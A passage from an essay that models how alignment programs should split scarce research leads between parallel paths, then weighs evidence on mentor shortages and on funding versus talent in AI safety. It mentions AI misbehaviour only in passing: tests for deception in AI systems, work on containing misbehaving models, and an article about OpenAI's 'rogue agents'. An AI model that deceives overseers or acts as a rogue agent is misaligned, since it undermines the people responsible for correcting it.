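| Exactly one of the two | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Each independently | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Both or neither | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

(One path of six gives 0.42 without the set-up loss and 0.35 with it.)

If both paths can work or neither can, and there is no set-up loss, two paths of six leads do exactly as well as one path of twelve. The second path adds effort but no protection against a false premise. If the two groups would also make the same mistakes, so that both succeed or both fail, twelve leads on two paths have the same 0.42 chance of success as six on one. Dividing six leads between two such paths would lower the chance to 0.30. A correlation of 0.5 in whether the paths can work halves the gain from dividing, to a little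 over 4 percentage points.

A shortage of leads could make the two paths more correlated. Scherer points out that trials within one organization may be correlated because the organization favors certain broad approaches. Three leads who leave a group of six to start a second path have probably spent years absorbing that group's assumptions. Leads from elsewhere are more likely to disagree with the group about something important, but recruiting them doesn't guarantee a different approach. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competition itself pushes rival teams toward overly similar projects.

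When setting up a path takes a lot of leads' time, dividing them between two paths isn't worthwhile even if the correlation between the paths is as favorable as possible. Suppose exactly one of the two paths can work. A program that divides its six leads is certain to have someone on the right path, but it has only a 26% chance of success because that path gets just one lead's worth of research.

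### When three parts must all succeed

Suppose a program succeeds only if all three of its parts succeed, and each part has six leads. With no set-up loss, one path per part gives the program a 7% chance of success (0.417³). Hiring another 18 leads for a second path on every part raises this to 29% (0.661³). Splitting the original 18 leads between two paths per part raises it from 7% to 13% (0.505³).

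If each path loses two leads' work, the same arrangements give 4%, 19% and 1.4%. Division, which had nearly doubled the program's chance of success, now cuts it by two-thirds.

The leads for a second path could also come from the other parts. Suppose one part keeps its six leads and adds a second path with four more, two from each of the other two parts. Without a set-up loss, that part's chance of success rises from 0.42 to 0.62, but the chance for each of the other two falls from 0.42 to 0.35. The program's overall chance rises only from 7.3% to 7.6%. With the set-up loss, it falls from 4.3% to 2.5%. If evaluators looked only at the duplicated part, the second path would seem a clear success.

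### Critical mass

The formula so far makes the first lead on a path the most productive one, with each later lead adding less. Kitcher thought this might not be realistic. Progress may be slow at first, speed up once a critical mass of workers has assembled, and slow again as the method approaches its limit. He described this with an S-shaped curve. If a path realizes its full potential with M leads, its chance of success with L leads is

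q(3(L/M)² − 2(L/M)³)

up to L = M, and q for any larger number. The following table applies the curve to six leads, again with q = 0.5, independent paths and no set-up loss.

| Leads a path needs to reach its full potential | One path of six | Two paths of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Kitcher reached a similar result for his two methods. If there are enough workers to staff both fully, the community should divide them. If there are only enough to staff one, or fewer, everybody should join the more promising method. If there are more than enough for one but too few for both, it may still be right to divide them, provided the methods are about equally promising. Dasgupta and Maskin generally favor parallel research, but they too conclude that society should pursue only one project if increasing returns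 to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) modeled academic research groups and argued that a group's quality depends far more on interactions within the group than on its members' average ability. Their approach yields two size thresholds for each discipline. *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010) defines the lower one as the smallest viable group size and the upper one as the size beyond which more staff do not significantly improve quality.

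The estimates vary widely between fields. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies the model to British groups in statistics and operational research, gives a lower critical mass of two or fewer in pure mathematics and about 20 in medical sciences. For statistics and operational research, the upper threshold was 18, and only five of 29 teams exceeded it.

These figures can't supply a value of M for alignment. They count the researchers in an academic group, who may work on many different problems, whereas M is the number of leads on one path. They also measure the quality of a group's research, not its chance of solving a particular problem. The existence of a critical mass is also disputed. *Academic research groups* (2015) defends the theory but acknowledges that multiple analyses of citation counts found no evidence of a critical mass, and that some small groups do as well as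 large ones or better. Group quality may also partly cause group size, since good groups attract staff.

Theoretical alignment work presumably resembles pure mathematics more than medical research. A path with a critical mass of one or two leads is much easier to duplicate than one that needs several specialists working closely together.

### Trying one path after another

A program with six leads could also put all of them on one path and, if it fails, move them to another. Over two periods this gives a 66% chance of success, the same as hiring six more leads and running both paths at once. The shortage then slows the program without lowering its chance of success. Scherer found that a mix of parallel and sequential work is usually better than running everything at once, but that the case for parallel work gets stronger as the benefits of success grow.

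Moving on after a failure is reasonable here because failure on a well-staffed path is strong evidence that the path can't work. If six leads work on a path for one period without success, the chance that it can work at all drops from 50% to 14%. They would then have only a 12% chance of success if they spent another period on it, compared with 42% on a fresh path.

Failure reveals much less about a path when few leads have worked on it. If three leads fail, the chance that their path can work drops only to 29%. If a path fails after just one lead's worth of research, the chance drops only to 43%, so the program has learned almost nothing about whether to continue. The success probabilities alone do not show this problem, which weakens Nelson's argument for starting several paths and cutting them as evidence arrives. Paths without enough leads produce little evidence for deciding which to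 cut.

If leads work on the paths in sequence, the deadline may not leave time for a second attempt, which is why the Manhattan Project ran its methods in parallel. Working in sequence also requires leads who are able and willing to switch. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists between methods and concludes that well-planned training is important. Kitcher noticed that when a method needs a critical mass of scientists, one person switching from the popular method can't make it viable, so several have to move together. He suggested that laboratory directors can solve this by taking their graduate students with them.

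### Can one lead serve several paths?

One objection is that an experienced lead can advise more than one path, as Rabi advised Los Alamos from the radar laboratory. Suppose shared advisers reduce the set-up loss on each of two paths from two leads' work to one. Each path then has two leads' worth of research, and together they have a 40% chance of success. A single path with all six leads that still loses two leads' work has a 35% chance, so dividing the leads is again the better choice.

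Sharing advisers can also make the paths less independent. An adviser who wrongly believes that a certain test detects deception in AI systems will approve plans that depend on it on either path. If the shared advice means that both paths can work or neither can, the pair's chance of success falls back to 35%, and the advantage of dividing disappears. Advice on running experiments, hiring and supervision carries less of this risk than advice on what to believe about the problem. If both projects follow one adviser's decisions, they amount to a single path.

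### Brooks's law

Another objection is that leads may add so little to an existing path that moving some of them away would barely slow it. The usual support for this is Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks formulated it in 1975, after adding programmers to a delayed project at IBM and concluding that he had delayed it further. Newcomers take time to become productive, and experienced staff have to stop work to teach them. Communication also becomes harder as a team grows. A team of six contains 15 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of twelve contains 66, while two separate teams of six contain 30 in total.

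This is a good reason to put newly hired leads on a second path. Even without counting communication, the model shows that six more leads raise the chance of success by 7 points on the first path and by 24 points on another. Coordination problems can also favor dividing an existing group. If six leads on one path slow each other down enough to do the work of four, while groups of three lose nothing, splitting the six across two paths raises the chance of success from 35% to 51%.

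But Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". It concerns projects that are already late, and it is much weaker when people join early or the work is easy to divide. It also doesn't imply that a path can spare the people it already has. Without coordination overhead, removing three of six leads lowers that path's chance of success from 42% to 30%. Part of the set-up loss comes from the time experienced staff spend teaching newcomers, so Brooks's reasoning can also be an argument against a new path made up mostly of people who still need training.

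### When scarcity raises the price

A shortage of research leads makes a second path take more away from other research when its leads would otherwise have done useful work on the first path or on another required part. The loss is greatest when the first path has few leads, because each one it loses then matters a lot. Set-up and supervision add to the loss, as does a large critical mass. Money can't prevent the loss if it only moves leads between paths, but it may reduce it by paying for managers and recruiters who take over some of the leads' other duties.

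In other cases, a second path costs about what the engineering precedents suggest, despite a shortage of leads. The second path may already have a lead, as the wartime separation methods did. The first path may have so many leads that losing a few would hardly affect it. Or the person who would run the second path may have little to contribute to the first, perhaps because they have a strong vision of their own and would fit poorly into someone else's agenda.

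A second path can still be worthwhile when it takes more of the leads' work. If each path loses two leads' work to set-up, dividing six leads between two paths lowers the chance of success, but dividing nine raises it slightly, from 44% on one path to 46% on paths of five and four. The gain is larger if a program keeps its original six leads on the first path and hires four more for a second. Its chance of success rises from 35% to 50%, compared with 45% if the new leads join the first path. With only two new leads, set-up would use all their work on a second path, so they would do more good on the first.

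A backup can be worthwhile even if it is smaller and less promising than the main path. In Kitcher's model, where at most one of the two methods can work, the best number of workers for the better method is N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2a. N is the total number of workers, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of working with unlimited effort, and a has the same meaning as before. With six leads and chances of 0.5 and 0.25, the best split is about four on the better method and two on the other. Splitting the leads remains worthwhile until the better method is about six times as promising. If setting up the backup used up two leads' work, a path that small would produce nothing, so small backups depend on keeping set-up losses low.

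All these calculations assume that somebody can see the whole field and assign people accordingly. Oppenheimer could do that at Los Alamos, but nobody can for alignment research as a whole. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves sensibly. When they could see only some of their colleagues, more of them chose the easier project, and when they could see few enough, nobody worked on the harder one. A field with enough leads for a second path can therefore still fail to open one if those leads can't see what others are working on.

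## How scarce are research leads and mentors in alignment?

A program has to divide six research leads between two paths only if it can't easily find more. Nobody seems to have counted the research leads in alignment, so the evidence on how hard they are to find comes mostly from interviews with employers and fellowships' application figures. Most of this evidence comes from MATS or from people who had been talking to MATS.

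### An early argument that leads limit parallel work

Complaints about a shortage of mentors predate most alignment fellowships and were circulating by 2021 in the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the alignment field. People argued that the best mentors were already busy and that every extra student took time from their other work. Newer people had more time, but they lacked context and were more likely to mislead a student. Mentorship could therefore grow only slowly, as students became mentors themselves. One objection was that many people mentor well when a program finds them students and stop when it doesn't, so part of the shortage might be a lack of introductions. Fellowships now make those introductions on a large scale and employers still report a shortage, so a lack of introductions can't have been the whole problem.

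Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, applied this thinking to parallel research in a memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023). He proposed that research contributors limit how fast work moves along one path, while research leads limit how many paths can run side by side. He wrote the memo as a list of points for discussion, in note form, and his examples are brief:

- Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, shrank partly because it couldn't hire or train more research managers.
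- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations, had stopped hiring for a long time. When one new researcher joined, it immediately hired five more people.
- Few people had founded alignment organizations, despite massive interest in the field.
- Anthropic was hiring a lot, but its safety teams were still small.

The MIRI example is the most informative because it shows a change, with five jobs following one person's arrival. But it is only one case, and the new researcher may have brought collaborators or a project that MIRI wanted to fund anyway. The last two examples have other possible explanations. A company may keep its safety teams small because it would rather spend on something else, and people may avoid founding organizations because it is risky.

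Kidd also explained why contributors should be easier to find. Programming bootcamps for alignment depend on machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, so they can grow without taking alignment researchers' time. Contributors also don't need to share the field's aims as fully as leads do, which widens the pool. A lead needs their own account of how AI could cause a catastrophe and how a project would help prevent it. They can't just adopt someone else's plan, because alignment has few clear tests of whether a project is succeeding, and a new kind of AI system can make an old plan irrelevant.

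Like Rogers-Smith, Kidd thought leads develop best through good mentorship, and he added that they need a group of peers. He wanted students to learn a mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it, and pointed to useful criticisms that MATS fellows had made of their mentors' agendas. These criticisms are some evidence of independence, although criticizing an agenda is much easier than starting a different one.

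### What employers wanted in 2024

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS asked employers about their needs in early 2024. They held 31 interviews, each lasting from half an hour to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts, among others. They promised anonymity and published what they saw as the consensus, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held a given view.

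They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments, and may start new agendas. The examples given include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators are strong experimentalists who work in quick cycles, usually on an existing agenda. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers or communicators.

These types only partly match the distinction between leads and contributors. A successful Connector is almost certainly a research lead. An experienced Iterator can be one too, and yams and colleagues put Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, in this group. Starting a research path from a new idea probably takes a Connector, but an experienced Iterator might be able to lead a second attempt based on an idea someone else has already worked out. An Amplifier usually can't set the research direction but can take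 some work off the person who does.

The interviews gave these priorities:

| Where the researcher would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research on a grant | Iterators | Connectors |

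Universities also mainly wanted Iterators, although they rated Connectors more highly than companies or small organizations did.

Employers' vacancies mostly show what would speed up the research paths they already have, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the field had plenty of research leads. The companies wanted people to run their backlog of experiments, and small organizations had their founders' ideas to pursue. An employer can have no use for a second agenda-setter even if the field badly needs one, because that person would naturally lead a separate path elsewhere.

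Starting that path on a grant would not have been easy either. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but they preferred proposals in a few established directions to many speculative new agendas. On this account, funders' preferences kept some would-be research leads from starting another path, regardless of how many mentors were available.

Funders and employers may have been cautious because it is hard to tell who would be a good lead. Judging an aspiring Connector reliably seemed to take extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another person with big ideas, the interviewee said "the ideas would have to be really good". Most organizations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of ideas. Large numbers of aspiring Connectors were applying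 to MATS and similar programs, so the shortage was of people whom others trusted to set a research direction.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said another reason so few employers look for Connectors is that anyone good at the work is already well known and employed, quite possibly as the head of an organization. If he is right, low demand is very weak evidence about how scarce Connectors are, because employers don't advertise for people they have no hope of hiring.

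### Why a shortage of supervisors makes employers selective

John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025, analyzed them, and wrote the report. MATS chose the organizations based on its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

Employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing. MATS suggested that training people who can set agendas may help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones.

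This is weak evidence of a trend because it compares two sets of impressions gathered by different interviewers. When a reader asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but that companies increasingly wanted an Iterator with some of a Connector's strengths, or at least exceptional research taste.

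More importantly, organizations with no supervision to spare hire only people who need very little of it, and these people tend to be experienced already. MATS calls this hyper-selectivity. It can prolong the shortage of supervisors, because juniors who never get a supervised job take longer to become supervisors themselves.

Redundant research paths may also be harder to start when organizations can't train juniors. According to MATS, these organizations end up seeking people who can set research agendas and work on their own from the start. A second path needs the same people to lead it, so the organizations have to compete for potential leads, perhaps to fill contributor roles. If they could train juniors, they might hire promising contributors instead and leave the experienced candidates free to open other directions.

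MATS doesn't say how many juniors one senior researcher can supervise before quality drops. Kidd said in the podcast that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18. He was speaking from memory about other organizations, and the transcript is machine-generated. If the figures are right, they are consistent with a shortage of managers, but they also suggest that the number of people one manager can supervise is fairly flexible. A manager can probably supervise 18 capable contributors more easily than 18 people who are learning to choose their own research questions.

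Some of this work doesn't require a research lead. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the spring 2026 review, says that among senior research staff, research managers are particularly hard to find. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, also calls research management a substantial bottleneck. Managers need some familiarity with the research and experience managing people, and those who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Both sources say a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well.

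This shortage is easier to relieve, because research managers can take over part of the work of setting up a second path. MATS already divides the job this way, with research managers working alongside its mentors.

### How independent is the evidence?

The four or five sources that seem to agree are not fully independent, because Kidd contributed to nearly all of them. He wrote the 2023 memo, co-authored the 2024 study and guided the 2025 one. The 80,000 Hours article mainly recounts a conversation with him, though the organization reports hearing similar things from other leaders. He also gave feedback on the spring 2026 review, which already relied heavily on MATS. That review does cite separate research by BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, as confirming the need for senior researchers.

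As a mentorship program, MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, and its 2025 report ends by inviting donations. But it consults dozens of mentors and employers, so it is well placed to notice a shortage, and it has published results that didn't especially suit it. For example, the 2024 study reported that few employers wanted to hire Connectors, a year after Kidd argued that research leads were the main limit on parallel work.

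The review, written after four months in the field, found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders. A shortage could be hard to see, because a researcher may take over a vacant leadership job out of duty, leaving no vacancy to count. The review also found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Its guess is that people start at most a few tens of AI safety organizations a year, and that perhaps only a few of these have much impact. Not all of these organizations do research, so the number of new research paths is presumably smaller still.

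### What the fellowship figures imply

The review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. It doesn't give the number of mentors they will have, but a rough calculation gives a range. If F fellows finish in a year and each mentor takes m fellows per round for r rounds a year, the programs need F/(mr) mentors.

| Fellows per mentor at a time | Mentors needed, one round a year | Mentors needed, two rounds a year |
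|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000–1,250 | 500–625 |
| 3 | 667–833 | 333–417 |
| 5 | 400–500 | 200–250 |

Even the lower figures are large for a field of this size. They suggest that most fellows can't be working closely with one of the few established research leads. Fellowships may still have enough mentors, since contributors can supervise many projects well.

Mentoring also takes a lot of time. If each of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows got two hours of a mentor's attention a week for ten weeks (the length of the MATS research phase in 2024), the mentoring would take 40,000 to 50,000 hours, or 20 to 25 years of full-time work. If the field had 100 research leads and they did all this mentoring, it would take a fifth to a quarter of their time. The real figure could be higher, because mentoring often continues after a short fellowship. Kidd said about 75% of MATS fellows stay for at least another six months,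 which would take about 50 more hours each at the same rate.

MATS had trained 446 fellows by January 2026, and according to Kidd, 80% went on to permanent jobs in AI safety. The review reports a similar figure for those who took part before 2025, and says 10% of them founded an AI safety organization. At that rate, the 446 fellows would include about 45 founders. Founding an organization is a poor measure of research leadership, since some founders do policy or training work and some organizations have several founders. Still, Kidd named several alumni who had started their own research directions, including the founders of Timaeus and Simplex.

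The review also finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The share of applicants who get a place somewhere can be higher, because people can apply to several programs. If 1,000 people all apply to the same five programs and each program has 30 places, every program accepts 3%, but together they have places for 150 people, or 15% of the applicants. The rate also depends on whom a program counts as an applicant. For its most recent program, MATS accepted 4% or 5% of those who filled in the first form, but about 7% of those who completed the process.

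Trends may be more informative than a single acceptance rate. Kidd said that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the best estimate he knew of for the field's growth was about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and the field by 25%, the number of applications per existing job doubles in about four years. Kidd speculated about the cause, suggesting that employers have a very high bar and that there may be too few founders.

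A mentor shortage should leave some qualified applicants without a place. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide updated in September 2026, says that programs have far more applicants than they can accept. But the review finds that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Both can be true if most applicants fall short of what the programs are looking for. A program with empty places is limited by its ability to find or recognize suitable fellows, so another mentor wouldn't help it much.

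MATS doesn't seem to be short of willing mentors either. Kidd thought mentor applications were growing by about 50% a year, and a committee decides which mentors to accept. MATS may instead be short of mentors whose research directions the committee rates highly, which is closer to a shortage of research leads than of supervision in general.

### Other reasons for selective hiring

Some employers turn away people they could supervise. According to the 2025 MATS interviews, several larger organizations had clear capacity to grow but couldn't, because internal rules limited the size of each team. An executive could change those rules without training any new research leads. The large companies also have much of the field's money and computing power, so their rules could matter a good deal.

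Another possibility is that employers are bad at recruiting. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one reader argued that organizations often leave hiring to staff who don't know the subject and have no clear standard for a good candidate. The reader said they then avoid risks and favor people they already know. This would produce the same selective hiring that MATS attributes to a shortage of supervisors.

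Some of the advice that employers gave MATS fits this explanation. They wanted structured evaluations from mentors they trusted, and some suggested four-week work trials that would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. According to the review, even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. A reviewer with thousands of applications and a few minutes for each will probably miss some good researchers.

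But the two explanations are hard to separate, because supervision affects how much harm a bad hire does. An organization with time to supervise can take a chance on someone and help them improve, while one without it has to choose well at the start. It would help to know whether organizations lower their bar for juniors after hiring another senior researcher. Kidd's story about MIRI suggests that at least one started hiring again, but a systematic comparison of many organizations would be far more convincing.

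Research leads are especially hard to recognize in advance. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. So even when fellows write good papers, it may be unclear whether they could lead a second research path.

Kidd also said that MATS doesn't give much weight to broad knowledge of the field when choosing fellows, mostly because mentors don't necessarily ask for it. He considered this a possible weakness, since broad knowledge helps people see gaps in the field and choose an original direction. A mentor with an existing project has good reason to prefer somebody who can start running experiments right away.

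### How many people work on aligning superhuman systems?

In June 2026, people in the field disagreed even about how many researchers were working on the central problem. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing an idea of Christiano's; a newly announced organization called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. They put most other safety work in different categories, such as measuring what models can do, preventing misbehaving models from causing harm, and developing policy.

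They wrote the post quickly, after talking to somebody who assumed a large part of the safety community worked on the problem. They later called its original title unnecessarily provocative and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line. Neither works on alignment, and they didn't claim other researchers were making a mistake.

One detailed reply to *PSA* estimated that "probably a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work. That work included research on supervising systems that are better than their supervisors, how training generalizes to new situations, interpretability, and testing models for bad behavior. The reply accepted that methods meant to work at any level of capability deserve more investment, but argued that researchers can also make progress by aligning slightly superhuman systems first and improving their methods as they go.

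Nobody in the exchange had done a census, and the two estimates differ mostly because of definitions. One commenter distinguished methods that should work for systems of any capability from methods that only need to work for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. The commenter also thought it inconsistent to include Google DeepMind's work on debate while leaving out other methods that also have limits. Others named organizations the list had missed.

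The definition also determines how much redundancy the field already has. If the goal is a method that works at any level of capability, there may be only a handful of paths, some with very few people working on them. If it is enough to align the first superhuman systems, there are many more. However, many of those paths probably assume that lessons from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones, and they could all fail together if that assumption is wrong.

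Only some of the few hundred researchers are research leads. With one lead for every five contributors, 300 people would include 50 leads. If they worked in large company teams with one lead for every 20 people, there would be 15.

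## Is alignment research limited by funding or by talent?

Alignment may have so few research leads because few people can do the job, or because nobody is paying more of them to do it. People in effective altruism, whose donors have funded much of the alignment research outside companies, have argued about this since at least 2015. They have tended to see talent as the limit when donations were plentiful and funding as the limit when donations fell.

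### The 2015 argument for talent

In 2015 many members of the effective altruism movement were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs to donate part of their salaries. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, Benjamin Todd called this emphasis on money one of the movement's more serious mistakes. He said a cause is short of a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would achieve much more than a donation equal to the worker's salary. Money can still buy progress in such a cause, but only slowly or at a high price.

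One way to estimate that price is to ask people what they would give up for a good hire. 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors this question. For an outstanding colleague, even the most cautious would have given up about £100,000 of funding a year, and two would have given up millions.

AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other major donors, including billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. He expected the imbalance to grow, because donations were about to rise steeply and he saw nothing that would increase the number of capable researchers as quickly.

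Todd also said that some donors held back because they doubted that anybody could make progress on the problem and wanted to see a demonstration first. Earlier demonstrations had led to large increases in funding. On this account, a good research lead can attract money more easily than funders can attract a good research lead.

80,000 Hours surveyed organizations about their hiring needs, and many said they would pay a lot to keep their recent hires. In 2018, 80,000 Hours warned against treating these answers as proof that the organizations urgently needed more staff. Losing someone who already does the job well sets an organization back, whereas hiring another person takes staff time and may not work out. The answers also concern people who were already helping an existing team, so they are weak evidence about what it takes to start a separate research path.

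### Could organizations just pay more?

Vipul Naik objected that an organization short of talent may be paying too little. A reader of the 2018 post by 80,000 Hours proposed a definition that allows for this. An organization would count as talent-constrained only if it couldn't readily find the people it needs despite offering competitive pay.

80,000 Hours agreed that organizations should seriously consider raising salaries for jobs they can't fill, but didn't think this would fully solve the problem. Searching and training take time whatever the salary, and many candidates don't care much about money. Offering a new hire more can also mean raising everyone else's pay. Suppose ten people earn $100,000 each, and their employer has to raise all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. The payroll goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the new person costs $210,000.

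Higher pay helps create redundant research paths only if it brings in people from outside alignment, such as experienced researchers from universities or from teams that make AI more capable. Todd thought in 2015 that higher pay wouldn't help much with AI safety, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. The skills still take years to acquire, but fellowships now turn away most of their applicants, so lack of interest is no longer a good reason to doubt that higher pay would help.

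### Talent in general and particular skills

80,000 Hours thought by 2018 that its talk of talent gaps had confused people. It said fields rarely lack talent in general and are usually short of people with specific skills. In work on AI, it listed shortages of machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work, people who could run small nonprofits, researchers who could make sense of poorly understood questions, and policy experts who could work in influential government jobs.

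The correction also explained why an organization could be desperate to hire and still reject nearly everyone. Jobs with narrower requirements are harder to fill, so a shortage is some evidence that most people can't easily help with it. An organization can also be short of both money and people, or of neither. Several organizations in the 2018 survey reported neither shortage, and 80,000 Hours suggested that they might instead lack management time or a clear plan.

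"Field-defining work" is close to what a research lead does, so the 2018 version keeps the claim for leads and drops it for most other people who might want to work on alignment. This makes it much easier to reconcile with the fact that, five years later, grantmakers began turning away people they would previously have funded.

### The shortage of money in 2023

In 2022 the philanthropic fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, encouraged many people to start safety projects. The fund was a large new donor that made grants quickly and with a low bar, and some people left their jobs because of it. After FTX collapsed that November, promised grants never arrived, and the people who had counted on them applied to other funders.

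In July 2023, an alignment researcher who lived on grants reported that funding had become scarce. A recent grant round had received far more applications above a basic bar than it could pay for, whereas for years grantmakers had said they could fund everything they found promising and still have money left over. The researcher was relaying conversations with grantmakers and didn't know whether the shortage would last.

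Much of the argument that followed was about the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. One skeptic pointed out that the fund still had about $2 million in the bank. The skeptic would have been more convinced of a funding shortage if the fund had spent everything and then published a list of further grants, worth say $10 million, that it wanted funded.

The fund replied that the balance was about $1.8 million, but it had already promised some of it to applicants. It was giving out more each month than it received, even though it had raised its bar for funding twice since November 2022. This is a fairly good answer, since $2 million wouldn't have lasted long for a fund that had spent around $5 million on AI safety the year before. But the fund also said it had too few people to assess applications, and that this problem had become worse that year.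 More money would have helped it only to the extent that someone had time to decide who should get it.

Open Philanthropy seemed to be in a different position. Some of its staff reportedly said that they had money but not enough qualified people to give it away. Others doubted this, because Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar after FTX collapsed and had explained that less money was available overall. Estimates for 2022 show how differently the two funders worked:

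| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI safety | Over $70 million | About $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

Evaluating a $1 million grant to a well-known organization may take no more work than evaluating a $10,000 grant to a stranger, so a funder with few staff and a lot of money has good reason to prefer large grants to established groups. An unknown researcher with a new idea is more likely to need a small grant, and in 2023 the main fund specializing in small grants was short of both money and assessors.

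An extra $1 million would have paid for about 26 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size. Many such grants let junior people study or finish a short project, so most of the 26 would not have started a new research path. But the applicants probably included a few people with their own research directions, and the extra money could have let them pursue those directions.

Even during the shortage, the head of one research nonprofit commented that they would rather hire someone above its hiring bar than have that person earn a high salary and donate, but that the two options were becoming much closer in value. This compares a hire with a donation directly, but it concerns jobs inside one organization, not the leadership of a second research path.

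### Were there too few organizations?

In 2023, the founder of a new safety organization argued that the field had plenty of capable people but too few places to employ them. The founder was hiring at the time and thought the rejected applicants could have staffed several more organizations. The founder guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure counted people who could contribute meaningfully within about a month, and the higher figure counted those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship.

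The higher figure therefore depends on having enough mentorship, which employers later told MATS was in short supply. The founder replied that people can learn to mentor by doing it, and that many fairly junior researchers would already be good at it. Some had managed people outside AI safety. Many experienced mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good pay, good colleagues and little reason to take on many newcomers.

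The founder gave a similar answer to the worry that there were too few research leads. The founder thought leadership was hard but learnable, and knew many people who had never led research but could probably run an agenda for 3 to 10 people. They could start without a great idea, spend a year reproducing or extending someone else's work, and develop their own ideas later.

If this is right, a second path would draw much less talent from the first than the number of established leads suggests. Its leaders would otherwise have been working outside alignment, so the first path would lose nothing. The founder made a similar point about failure, saying that if a new organization closed, its staff could look for jobs at the others and would have more experience than before.

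However, a team that starts by extending another group's agenda usually inherits that agenda's assumptions, and becomes more independent only if its leaders later develop different ideas. The founder also acknowledged that people who can both build an organization and guide a good agenda may be quite rare, which sounds a lot like a shortage of research leads.

Under the argument's proposal, funders could offer a group of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, to cover salaries, computing, an office and other costs. $1 million would therefore support between 3 and 10 people for a year. That could fund an attempt to start a second research path, but success would depend on whether anyone in the group turned out to be able to lead it.

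### How much money is there now?

Funding has grown a lot since then. The estimates below date from mid-2026 and are based mainly on public grant records and funders' statements. They cover AI safety broadly, including policy and training as well as alignment research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
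| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million |

These figures add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.78 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The 2026 figure for Coefficient is probably too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, with about half going to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. The other half has to cover AI safety, animal welfare, biosecurity and several other areas. But even if AI safety gets only $500 million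 of that half, the 2026 total would be about $1.28 billion, more than twice the 2025 total.

Only part of this money pays for alignment research. The Coefficient team that funds technical safety work granted about $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. In 2015, $11 million had seemed enough to fund the good proposals. The field can evidently use far more money now, although it has had ten years to grow.

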